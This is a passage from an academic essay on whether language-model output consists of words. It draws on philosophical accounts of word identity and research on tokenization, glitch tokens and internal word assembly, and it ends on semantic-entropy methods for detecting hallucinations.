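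Her reply to the accidental inscription is better, but it doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who holds up an accidental "Nice day today" can convey that it is a nice day, but people can also convey things without words, for example by holding up an umbrella to tell someone that it is raining. So an inscription's usefulness for communication doesn't prove that it contains words. But a viewer has to guess what the umbrella means, whereas they can read the inscription using their knowledge of English. Cappelen can say that this is just what we do with words.

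Kaplan's own remarks do not entirely support Stojnić's view. He imagines that everyone has forgotten *Hamlet*, every copy is gone, and a million monkeys at typewriters then produce the same text. He says this would be a new work of fiction, created by monkeys, with a new name for a new prince. His point is about continuity, and he may not be quite serious, but he seems to allow a name that nobody intended to write.

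*Understanding the Debate on the Metaphysics of Words* suggests that Cappelen and Kaplan are answering different questions. On this reading, Cappelen asks what people call a "word", while Kaplan asks what makes a word the thing it is. A scribble produced with the right intention could then be an occurrence of a word even if nobody would call it one. Cappelen and Kaplan may partly be talking past each other, but they still disagree, because Cappelen's conventions are about which things count as the same sign and so also answer Kaplan's question.

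### Three observers

How much form can settle also depends on what else an observer knows. A text-only observer sees or hears the output and knows the language, including its current spellings, but doesn't know where the output came from. An informed observer also knows the output's context and history, such as who produced it, what they had been talking about, and how their community uses its words. A process observer can also examine the steps that produced the output. Psychologists can reconstruct some of these steps in people from speech errors, and researchers can record a language model's activations directly.

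| Case | Text-only observer | Informed observer | Process observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colour" and "color" | Can settle it for current spellings | Can also settle it for obsolete ones | Learns nothing more that matters |
| A grunt meant as "dog" | Cannot settle it | Can often guess the intended word | Can find out whether the speaker selected "dog", but not whether a grunt is good enough |
| "Bank" | Can settle it if the surrounding text makes it clear | Can usually settle it | Can settle it, if the selected entry decides the word |
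| Marks left by a wave | Cannot tell them from writing | Can find out that nobody wrote them | Learns nothing more that matters |

Knowing the context can also mislead. In one of Tasker's examples, people are discussing a river bank when one of them says "I'm going to the bank", meaning the financial kind. The others misunderstand until the speaker walks off in an unexpected direction. An informed observer who saw this would correct the mistake, but one who heard only the conversation would probably make it too.

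Sometimes only the process observer, who examines how a speaker produced a sentence, can tell which word the speaker selected. Stojnić imagines someone who says "My grandmother lied" but means that she died. The speaker may have selected "died" and mispronounced its first sound, or may have selected "lied" by accident. The two errors sound the same, and an informed observer who knows about the death can work out what the speaker meant in either case, but not which error occurred.

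All three observers could learn exactly how the wave moved the sand and still disagree about whether the marks are words, because Cappelen and Stojnić would apply different criteria to the same facts. A similar disagreement would remain about the grunt, even if a process observer established that the speaker selected "dog" and that the error came later. That would be enough for Stojnić to count the grunt as "dog", but not for Hawthorne and Lepore.

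## How a model's text pieces relate to words

A language model's text is already divided into numbered pieces called model tokens. These have an exact criterion of identity, which words seem to lack. But model tokens often don't match word boundaries, so the model has to recover the words from the pieces.

### Building a vocabulary

"Tokenization" means both creating a vocabulary of text pieces and cutting text into those pieces, as Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues point out in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024). The usual method for both is byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues describe in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). It first splits a large body of text into bytes, the small units in which computers store text (an unaccented English letter takes up one byte). It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece and adds that piece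 to the vocabulary.

Suppose the text consists of "cat" five times, "hat" four times and "car" three times. The vocabulary starts with the letters c, a, t, h and r.

| Stage | "cat" (5 times) | "hat" (4 times) | "car" (3 times) | Most frequent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | c, a, t | h, a, t | c, a, r | a + t (9 times) |
| After one merge | c, at | h, at | c, a, r | c + at (5 times) |
| After two merges | cat | h, at | c, a, r | h + at (4 times) |
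| After three merges | cat | hat | c, a, r | (stop here) |

The vocabulary now has eight pieces. We can number the letters 1 to 5 in the order above, "at" 6, "cat" 7 and "hat" 8. To cut new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. The word "chat" first becomes "c", "h" and "at", then "c" and "hat". The method chooses merges only by counting pairs, so a piece like "hat" can appear in a word with an unrelated meaning.

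OpenAI's GPT-4o model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 model tokens. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) report in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* that its tokenizer has a single piece for "measurement" but splits "girlfriend" into "girl" and "friend", "organizing" into "organ" and "izing", and "strawberry" into "str", "raw" and "berry". A larger vocabulary lets a model write the same text in fewer steps but gives it more options at each step.

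### An exact criterion, but not for words

Two occurrences belong to the same model token if and only if they have the same number, and they are distinguished by their positions in the sequence. Having the same number is a transitive relation with no borderline cases, such as a grunt meant as the word "dog". The numbers can be compared only within one vocabulary, because number 7 may be a different string in another model's vocabulary.

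A tokenizer may split one word into several tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. Many tokenizers also include the preceding space in a token, so the same word can have different token IDs at the start of a text and in the middle.

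One model token can also be used for several words. For example, the tokenizer splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling". If "bank" has a single token ID, the riverside and the lender share it. Some pieces are longer than a word. *MUTANT* (2025) describes a tokenizer that switches to multi-word pieces for the last 10% of its vocabulary.

Every occurrence of "bank" starts with the same vector, whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. Attention to the earlier text can then give "bank" one vector after "she rowed to the" and another after "she paid the money into the". Later text can't change the vector at that position. For example, "Space" might begin "Space Needle" or "Space Jam", and Feucht and colleagues note that a model can't add information about Seattle until it reaches "Needle".

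If a word's vectors group by sense across many sentences, that is better evidence that a model separates the word's senses than a difference between two vectors. The vectors for "bank" differ even between two sentences about lenders.

### One string cut in different ways

In the small vocabulary above, the string "cat" can be encoded as piece 7, pieces 1 and 6, or pieces 1, 2 and 3. The tokenizer always uses piece 7, so that is the canonical tokenization and the other two are non-canonical. The model receives different numbers in each case, but a reader sees the same three letters, unlike with "colour" and "color", where the spelling changes.

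Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define what it would take for a model to treat all the cuts of a string *x* as the same text:

$$f(t_1) \approx f(t_2) \quad \text{for all } t_1, t_2 \in \mathcal{T}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the set of all sequences of model tokens that spell *x*, and *f* gives the model's output for a sequence. The condition requires only approximate equality, so it has the same problem as a similarity threshold. In practice, researchers compare scores on standard tests.

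Zheng and colleagues ran models on 20 such tests with the text cut into pieces at random. The models had been through instruction tuning, a later stage of training on examples of requests and good responses. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. Cutting the text into single characters lowered these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. These results are surprisingly good for input unlike anything in the models' training.

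Splitting the same text into different tokens can greatly change a model's performance. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. The model therefore doesn't treat the two splits as the same text.

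Zheng and colleagues also tested how models handle correctly spelled words split into unusual pieces. When told to correct any typos, Llama-3.1-8B repeated such words correctly more than 90% of the time, both with and without instruction tuning. But when given one of these words and a real misspelling and asked which was misspelled, both versions did about as well as guessing. So the models seem to identify the right word but treat it as misspelled. Models without instruction tuning even imitated the supposed misspellings, writing phrases such as "I aam glade tio hear".

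The results for English are also better than those for many other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three models in 27 languages and found that, with unusual cuts, performance dropped by a relative average of about 10% for Gemma-3-12B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the drop remained when they used only cuts of nearly the same length as the canonical one, so most of it does not seem to come from the longer sequences that unusual cuts normally produce. On a question-answering test, the drop was 14.6% for the smallest version of Qwen3 they tried and 10.8% for the largest. All these models are small by current standards, so the largest current models may do better.

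Models rarely generate text in unusual tokenizations. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the canonical tokenization accounts for nearly all of the probability a model gives to a text, although combining it with other tokenizations can still add useful information.

### Assembling words from pieces

If models can recover a word from unfamiliar pieces, something inside them may represent the whole word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested this by comparing real words with non-words. (The first author is Guy Kaplan, not the philosopher David Kaplan.)

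One experiment used 10,000 English words that the Llama 2 tokenizer cuts into two to four pieces. Non-words were made by swapping pieces between words while keeping each piece in its usual position, so that "ing" still came at the end. Both groups were run through Llama-2-7b, and the vector at the last piece was recorded after each of the model's 32 layers. A simple classifier then labelled each test item as a word or non-word, based on the labels of the four known items with the most similar vectors.

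In the first few layers, the classifier did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy rose between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% at layer 13 and fell slightly after layer 20.

To check whether the model was only responding to pieces that often occur together, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last piece of longer words. The pieces up to that point also often occur together, but the classifier reached only 61%, which makes the simplest version of that explanation unlikely. However, the vector there contains no information about the final piece, so the control can't show how the model would respond to a complete, familiar sequence that isn't a word. Common phrases would have been a useful comparison.

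Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the vector at the last piece represents a particular word. They split words that have their own vocabulary entry, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". By layer 15, the vector at the last piece matched the original word's entry better than any other in more than 80% of cases. Words without their own entry need a different test, so the researchers inserted the last piece's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. For 77.4% of these words, the model succeeded with the vector from at least one layer. The model may not assemble the other 22.6% from their pieces, or the test may fail to detect them.

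Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the model token at a vector's position or a nearby one. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a multi-token word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other positions. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and suggest that a representation of the whole word overwrites the individual tokens. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the model could store it in a form the probe can't read.

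Erasure is also a poor test for individual words. Feucht and colleagues used it to list the words that Llama-2-7b treats as units in 500 Wikipedia articles. Of the roughly 1,800 sequences they recovered, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the list included fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles.

Models can copy text exactly even if a word's last position no longer encodes the word's pieces, because the pieces remain available at their own positions. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that some attention heads copy pieces and others copy whole words. The first group attends to the next piece to be copied, while the second attends to the end of a multi-token word and carries information about the whole word. Disabling the first group in Llama-2-7b left the model unable to copy nonsense but still able to translate words. Disabling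 the second group damaged translation but not the copying of nonsense. With 32 heads of the first group disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines".

### Why some cuts work and others fail

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) examined how models assemble words from pieces by comparing words that have their own number with artificial cuts of the same words. When "advanced" was cut into "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2-7b made nearly the same predictions about the next model token as it did for the whole word. When it was cut into "advance" and "d", which a person would probably find more natural, the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had started a new word.

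Busigin and Pinter measured success by the cosine similarity between the late-layer vectors for the cut word and the whole word. The model's top prediction was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time among the fifth of cuts with the highest similarity, and 24% of the time among the lowest fifth. Success is therefore a matter of degree, and there is no cutoff in these measurements above which a cut counts as the word.

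Busigin and Pinter then copied activations between runs to find out which parts of the model build a word's representation from its pieces. For example, the model successfully combines "po" and "or" into a representation of "poor", but fails to combine "err" and "or" into one of "error". When the successful and failed runs shared their last piece, as these do, copying the second layer's attention output from the successful runs to the failed ones closed 53% of the gap between them. When they shared their first piece, as in "fo/lder" and "fo/od", copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the MLP's output closed 53% of the gap. Attention seems to bring in information about the earlier piece, which the MLP then combines with the last one. They found the same pattern in all twelve models they tested, although some models needed more layers than others.

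It is less clear whether the model looks words up in a stored list. Kaplan and colleagues argue that MLPs retrieve words from an "inner lexicon". Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup, because gradually increasing the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength improved the result smoothly. This evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because even if the MLP had retrieved a stored vector, adding half of that vector could have had part of the effect. Kaplan and colleagues also describe the lexicon as "soft", with each word combining several vectors, so the two accounts may not differ much.

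Busigin and Pinter's method also compares against a whole-word vector, so it can't be applied to words that lack one, such as "northeastern" and most rare words and names. Even a complete account of how models assemble words would not settle whether the results are words of English.

### Glitch tokens

A token can have an exact identity even if the model has learned almost nothing about it. In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins documented vocabulary entries that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't repeat when asked, according to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026). The best known of these "glitch tokens" is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

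Glitch tokens arise because engineers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, as Land and Bartolo explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). A username that is common in the first collection may get its own number, then hardly appear in the second. Merging also leaves unused fragments. In the small example above, every "at" ends up inside "cat" or "hat", so piece 6 stays in the vocabulary but never appears when the tokenizer cuts that text. Similarly, "TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary is left over from "TheNitromeFan". The multi-word pieces in *MUTANT* help, since that tokenizer had far fewer glitch tokens than a standard one of similar size.

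Training does little to the input vector of a piece that never appears in the training data, so in many models the vector stays short or shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo used this and similar signs to find pieces that might be undertrained, then tested them with prompts that would normally make a model repeat a piece. They typically confirmed that between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary was undertrained.

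The same entry can be a glitch token in one model and not in another. GPT-2 and GPT-J share a tokenizer, but Land and Bartolo confirmed "SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained only in GPT-J. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 7B also share a tokenizer, and they found 10 under-trained entries in the first and 178 in the second. So knowing which model token is in the input doesn't tell us whether the model can use it. A model that receives only a number doesn't have the sound or spelling that usually lets a person repeat an unfamiliar word.

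*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It uses a much broader definition, under which a token is a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that standard, 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary counts as glitch tokens, but many of these may be common in the training data. About a fifth of the glitch tokens fail only the counting test.

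In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library but describes "fortawesome", a single glitch token, as a game about building forts. They repair such errors by replacing the glitch token with other pieces that spell exactly the same string, which fixed an average of 85.1% of glitch tokens across ten models. Splitting text in unusual ways generally makes a model perform worse, but it helps here because the model has learned more about the smaller pieces than about the whole.

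A repair for glitch tokens has to apply to one token at a time. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merges that create them, but this damaged other entries. Without the glitch token "rastructure", the tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B can no longer build "Infrastructure", and the model fails the tests on a word it could handle before.

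## Whether a language model's output consists of words

If someone asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain, it may answer "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The answer is spelled like an English sentence, but so were the marks that the wave left on the beach. Kaplan's view of words leads to a short argument that neither contains any words:

1. A string is an occurrence of a word only if its producer intended to produce that word.
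2. Language models do not have such intentions.
3. Therefore, language models do not produce words.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, derive from Kaplan's view that a language model's output contains no words, a conclusion they reject. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks Claude's answer contains words must reject a premise or mean something else by "word".

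### The case for the premises

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend versions of both premises in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their own conclusion is about meaning, and they don't deny that models output expressions, which they take to be strings of characters. But they accept the standard view that the "bat" that flies and the "bat" used in baseball are two words with the same form. If nothing determines which meaning an output of "bat" has, it is hard to see what could determine which of the two words it is.

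Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to mean the sports equipment, and on that interpretation what she said is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false, which suggests that Sita's state of mind determines which word "bat" she used, however reasonable her listeners' interpretation is.

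Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the intention can be implicit, which answers the objection that people don't form an intention for each word they say. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat. If her belief contains the animal concept and leads her to speak, that connection between the concept and her speech is her implicit intention. She doesn't need to think about words or conventions. This requirement is more plausible than Kaplan's, but slips of the tongue are still a problem for it, because the concept of a racket led the tennis player to say "bat".

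The argument for the second premise starts with the fact that a model receives only numbered tokens, and the numbers don't indicate which tokens are words. The model also uses the same initial vector for "bat" the animal and "bat" the club. Even if that vector caused the model to output "bat", it could not determine which of the two words the output was.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans once they have been turned into numbers, so nothing available to the model indicates that its numbers stand for language. Training only adjusts the model to predict the next number, and they argue that its intention, if it has any, is to make that prediction. They also point out that when Sita chooses between ways of answering a question, all her options express the same belief, whereas a model's next piece is drawn partly at random from options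 that can lead to contradictory answers.

The point about numbered tokens is correct, but only for the model's input. Attention can then give the two words different vectors, as it can with "bank", so the shared number doesn't show that the model treats them alike. The point about training is also weaker than it looks, because a network trained to predict what follows "the vampire turned into a" may do better if it represents the animal. We can't tell whether it does from its training goal and would have to examine the trained network. The random draw is a more serious problem, because it makes it less clear what in a model corresponds to choosing a word.

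Stone and Stojnić accept the second premise for a different reason. Developers train chatbots to produce text that human raters would prefer, and nothing guarantees that this training consistently favours text that conveys a particular message. This is evidence against an intention to communicate. Kaplan's generating intention requires less, since a person can intend to say the word "racket" without intending to communicate anything. A model could therefore lack communicative intentions and still be able to intend to produce a word, so the second premise is easier to defend for meaning than for words.

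### Strings and full-blown speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, avoid the argument by using "word" to mean a concrete instance of a string of symbols, whether or not it means anything. In this sense, models uncontroversially output words. They are open about this choice, which they make because they are asking whether a model's word "Peano" refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano and don't want to assume that models have intentions.

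The thin sense is useful for that purpose, but it doesn't answer the argument. Mandelkern and Linzen contrast a model with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell a sentence about Peano. In the thin sense, the ants have produced words too. The thin sense also treats the two words spelled "bats" as one, so it can't distinguish them.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that referring could require at most a lightweight intention to use a name as one's speech community does. They think a young child can have this intention without being able to describe it, and they leave open whether models have it.

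Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the second premise. They hold that sophisticated models such as ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. They think it is a mistake to conclude from low-level computational details that a chatbot is "just" a text predictor. According to Stone and Stojnić, they rely instead on how people make sense of chatbots, by attributing a whole network of attitudes and abilities to them. Stone and Stojnić object that this doesn't explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be.

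An attributed intention also can't be an observer's evidence that a model's output is English. An observer who credits Claude with intending to say that Madrid is the capital of Spain has already read its output as English. Cappelen and Dever could reply that we interpret people in the same way, working out their words and intentions together. But Cappelen doesn't need this defence to show that chatbots produce words, because he argued in 1999 that a word needs no intention, and the output has the right form under the conventions of English.

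### Originalism-plus-Transfer

Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise without going back to identifying words by their visible form. They rely on Stojnić's account in *Just Words*, called Originalism-plus-Transfer. "Originalism" refers to the coining of a word and "transfer" to its spread from one speaker to another.

The account keeps Kaplan's picture of words as coined and passed on, but the entry that a speaker selects from the mental lexicon determines the word, whatever the speaker intended. Writing *i(u)* for the entry selected in producing an utterance *u*, and *o* for the coining to which an entry traces back, the criterion is:

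$$u \text{ and } u' \text{ are of the same word if and only if } o(i(u)) = o(i(u'))$$

This criterion has two levels, and the relation it defines is transitive as long as each utterance comes from one selected entry and each entry goes back to one coining. It counts "dog" and "dogs" as the same word because English speakers store a single entry for both. It counts the "racket" used in sports and the "racket" that means noise as different words, because the first goes back through French and Latin names of games to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the second began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound.

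A word can also split into two. English "parent" and Italian "parente" both come from Latin *parens*, but the Italian word means "relative". Stojnić holds that when a community settles on a new meaning for an old form, it has coined a new word, usually without noticing. As evidence, she points out that "All relatives are parents" has no true reading, even for someone who speaks both languages. If "parent" and "parente" were one word with two meanings, we would expect at least a bilingual speaker to hear a true reading.

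When a word's meaning changes gradually, there seems to be no date at which the new word began. Stojnić replies that a new convention can start in a small group and then spread, so the old and new words exist side by side for a time. This is plausible for slang, but the same vagueness arises within the small group, which also has to settle on the new meaning at some point. Few everyday questions about words depend on such dates.

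### The extension to models

To apply the account to a chatbot, Stone and Stojnić first describe a lexical entry without mentioning people. In most psychological models, an entry is a node in a network. A node is the entry for "racket" because of its connections, which determine which concepts activate it and which grammar and sounds it activates. A trained language model is also a lasting network through which activity spreads, so it could contain something that plays the role of a lexical entry.

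Stone and Stojnić then explain how a model could acquire such entries. Early in training, the vectors for different occurrences of "racket" vary only slightly and at random. Training improves the model's predictions of nearby text by pushing some of these vectors in a direction that makes "serve" and "fault" more likely, and others in a direction that makes "din" and "banging" more likely. They compare this to a person who knows only the sports word, hears "cut the racket", and has to infer that this "racket" is an unfamiliar word and not a piece of equipment to be cut. A model makes the corresponding adjustment gradually, over a vast number of examples.

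The history comes from the training texts. When people wrote "racket" in those texts, they selected an entry that goes back to one of two coinings. If a model acquired its own entries from these occurrences, those entries go back to the same two coinings.

Finally, the entries have to affect the text the model generates. Stone and Stojnić argue that the trained representations become active again and shape the output. On their view, "racket" in a model's sentence about tennis is an occurrence of the sports word because of which entry the model selected and where that entry came from. They allow exceptions. For example, an output disrupted by a glitch token may contain a different word from the one it appears to contain, or no word at all.

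*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* disputes that training texts connect a model's output to the history of the words in them. It replies to the philosopher Steffen Koch, who argued that a model inherits the reference of names from the people who wrote its training data. The essay compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. The fact that Kant was expressing a thought makes no difference to the count, and the essay argues that training texts likewise give a model only data about sequences of words. Some of its evidence about training comes from ChatGPT's answers, which largely repeat published descriptions, but the comparison doesn't depend on them.

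A causal chain from a word's coining to a model's output is not enough to make the output a word. A table of word counts also depends on what people wrote, and nobody would say that the table had learned a language. The chain has to pass through something that the model acquired as a word. Stone and Stojnić can agree, since they hold that supplying a model with text is not enough. The model has to organise the text into words.

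The essay's own proposal is that a model's names refer because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant sentences. Even if this explains reference, it doesn't help much to identify words. The designers' general intention that ChatGPT should answer questions well can't determine which "racket" it produced in a particular sentence, because none of them had that sentence in mind.

### Parrots, recorders and chatbots

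In *Just Words*, Stojnić denied that parrots and recording devices produce words, because they lack a human mental lexicon and language faculty and because they don't have the right causal and historical connections. Taken literally, the first reason also excludes language models. Stone and Stojnić accept that models learn language differently from humans, from far more text than any child encounters. To include models, the account has to drop the word "human" and require only something that functions as a lexicon.

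This is a real change, but there is a reason for it. A recorder stores a sound and plays it back. It has no separate entries for the two words "racket", can't put either into a new sentence, and stores words the same way it stores a sneeze. If a model has learned to tell the two words apart and to combine each with other words, it differs from the recorder in the respects that made the lexicon important. The revised account also has to leave open whether an unusually well-trained parrot might produce words.

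Stone and Stojnić themselves introduce the harder case, an imagined bot that retrieves passages from a collection of texts and joins them with simple paraphrasing. They call this process mindless but hold that its output still consists of English expressions, because the passages and the paraphrases have suitable histories. A bot that only retrieved passages would be very like a recorder, and a recording of someone speaking also has a suitable history, so it isn't obvious why the bot would output words and the recorder wouldn't.

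One way to remove the conflict is to distinguish producing a word from copying an occurrence of one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the machine preserves what Carson wrote. A recording can also contain a speaker's words, although the recorder selected none of them. The passages the bot retrieves would then be copies, and the question of whether it selected the words would arise only for its paraphrases.

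Language models do both. When a model recites a famous poem, its output may be a copy in this sense, whatever happens inside the model. A word the user has just invented is a harder case. Stojnić says that people can repeat a new word they haven't yet learned by holding it in working memory, but only if they process it as language and don't merely imitate a sound. The experiments on copying found separate attention heads for pieces of words and for whole words, which suggests that a similar distinction exists in models. A model that repeats an invented word piece by piece would be closer to the recorder.

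### Looking for the selected word

The main gap in the argument is whether models have anything like a selected entry. Stone and Stojnić think there is strong evidence that they do, and cite Coenen and colleagues (2019) and Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021). Both studies examined BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite the same studies and report that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word fall into different clusters for its different senses.

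This is good evidence that a model can tell the words apart when it reads them, but not that it selects one of them when it writes. A chatbot produces "bat" from the vector at the previous position, and computes a vector for "bat" only afterwards, when any selection is over. The clusters would therefore look the same if the model settled on a sense only when it read its own output.

The experiments on an inner lexicon have mostly the same limitation, since they examined words in a model's input. The repetition test by Kaplan and colleagues is more relevant to output, because it showed that one internal state can cause a model to produce a whole word. But it didn't test whether homonyms have separate states.

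Mandelkern and Linzen suggest a test based on the right kind of evidence. Suppose a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", which could be about the fruit or the bird. If it is about the bird, they expect the model to have given other birds a higher probability. An observer can read these probabilities at the position where the model produced "kiwi", so close alternatives such as "emu" and "ostrich" would be evidence of what led to the output.

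An intervention would be better evidence. Researchers could look for a part of the activation that is present before the model writes about kiwi birds, remove it, and see whether "kiwi" becomes less likely. They could do the same for the fruit. If removing the bird part lowered the probability of "kiwi" from 0.30 to 0.05, but removing the fruit part lowered it only to 0.29, this would suggest that the model had selected the word for the bird.

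But both removals might lower the probability to about 0.15. The two words share a model token with a single score, so a state that favours the bird and a state that favours the fruit can both add to that score. The random draw then picks the model token, and nothing picks one word over the other. Human speakers select only the most active entry. If a model has no comparable competition between entries, some of its outputs fail the criterion because they don't come from one selected entry. A later remark about endangered birds would show readers how to take the sentence, but it would come too late to affect the model's selection.

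Such cases are probably uncommon, since most sentences strongly favour one word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a chatbot that, when asked whether any mammals can fly, answers that a bat is a mammal with the ability to fly. They say there is no fact about what "bat" means here, and that readers choose the animal because it makes the answer useful. But if an intervention showed that a representation of the animal had produced "bat" and a representation of sports equipment had contributed nothing, it would be strange to say that the choice was entirely the reader's.

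Even a successful intervention might identify a concept rather than a word. A state that makes "racket" likely in English and "raquette" likely in French represents the thing that tennis players hold, rather than either word. The vocabulary entry for "racket" is specific to the spelling, but the words for the noise and the equipment share it, so neither the state nor the vocabulary entry is a lexical entry by itself. Stone and Stojnić could answer that a lexical entry's identity lies in its connections, so the relevant unit is the whole pathway from the concept to the spelling. In that case, researchers should look for two pathways to the same spelling that they can disable separately. They should also check that the pathway for "colour" leads to "color" when a user asks for American spelling, since a change of spelling doesn't change the word.

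When a word is written in several pieces, there is also a question of when the model selects it. If a model writes "patrolling" as "pat" and "rolling", the random draw may produce "pat" while "patting" is still possible. If an internal state already favours the whole word, the model has selected it before writing the first piece. Otherwise, the word is determined only as the pieces appear, and the comparison with human speakers is weaker.

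### What the three observers can establish

A reader who has only the text can apply the thin sense of "word" and can often tell the fruit from the bird by the surrounding sentences. But the reader can't tell a chatbot's answer from the ants' tracks, a distinction that matters to both Kaplan and Stojnić. Unless Cappelen is right that a word needs only the right form, the reader has nothing to use in place of the intention.

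Someone who knows that an output came from a model trained on human writing can reasonably presume that it consists of words. We presume much the same about what strangers say, though we never inspect their mental lexicons. The presumption about models is only as strong as the evidence that models in general select words, and it can fail for glitch tokens and for outputs like the doubtful "kiwi".

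The process observer can test the presumption without first deciding whether the model meant anything. The test also bears on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of the first premise, because they define an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. If researchers found separate pathways for the two words "bat", Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the representations refer to animals or sports equipment. But that objection would be about meaning, and would no longer show that the model had failed to select between the two words.

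On Stojnić's account, however, a process observer with complete access to a model's weights would still need to know where the training data came from to tell which words the model produces. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English\*, that has the same grammar as English but entirely different meanings. If the texts in the two languages had the same statistical patterns, a model trained on either would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same outputs. The two models would still produce different words on Stojnić's account, because their entries would go back to different coinings.

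## When two outputs say the same thing, and where one claim or step ends

If someone asks a model for the capital of France ten times, it may write "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". These are different strings, but most readers would say the model gave one answer. Researchers want to count answers this way because a model that keeps changing its answer is often wrong. The count depends only on how the text reads, so they don't have to decide whether the output consists of words.

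### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) counts two answers as the same if each entails the other. One sentence entails another if the first can't be true unless the second is too. The paper applies this test to each answer together with the question. The word "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

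Their method starts by sampling several answers to one question, often ten. A smaller model, trained to detect entailment, then compares the answers and sorts them into groups. The last step computes the semantic entropy of the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

Here *p(c)* is the probability of group *c*, which we can estimate as the share of sampled answers in that group. The entropy is zero if all the answers are in one group and rises as they spread more evenly over more groups.

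Suppose that ten answers, no two with the same wording, fall into groups of seven, two and one:

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

If each string counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), which is the highest possible value for ten answers. The model would look completely undecided even though seven of its ten answers agree.

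The judge compares the answers using only the question and the text, so the comparison doesn't require knowing what the model intended, or whether it intended anything.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested how well the measure predicts mistakes. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy based on exact wording. The models, such as LLaMA 2, are far weaker than current ones. The method also can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero.

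### How well the judge compares answers

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that comparing answers is the weak part of such methods, and that researchers have put too much effort into the formulas that follow. They gave an entailment model 1,000 pairs of correct answers, one much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The average similarity was 0.29, when it should have been close to 1.

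Another method turns each answer into a vector and groups answers by the distances between vectors, as *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) does. With general-purpose vectors, this can lead to the opposite mistake, grouping answers that mean different things. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the two versions still had an average cosine similarity of 0.91. For example, "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" have the same topic and nearly the same words.

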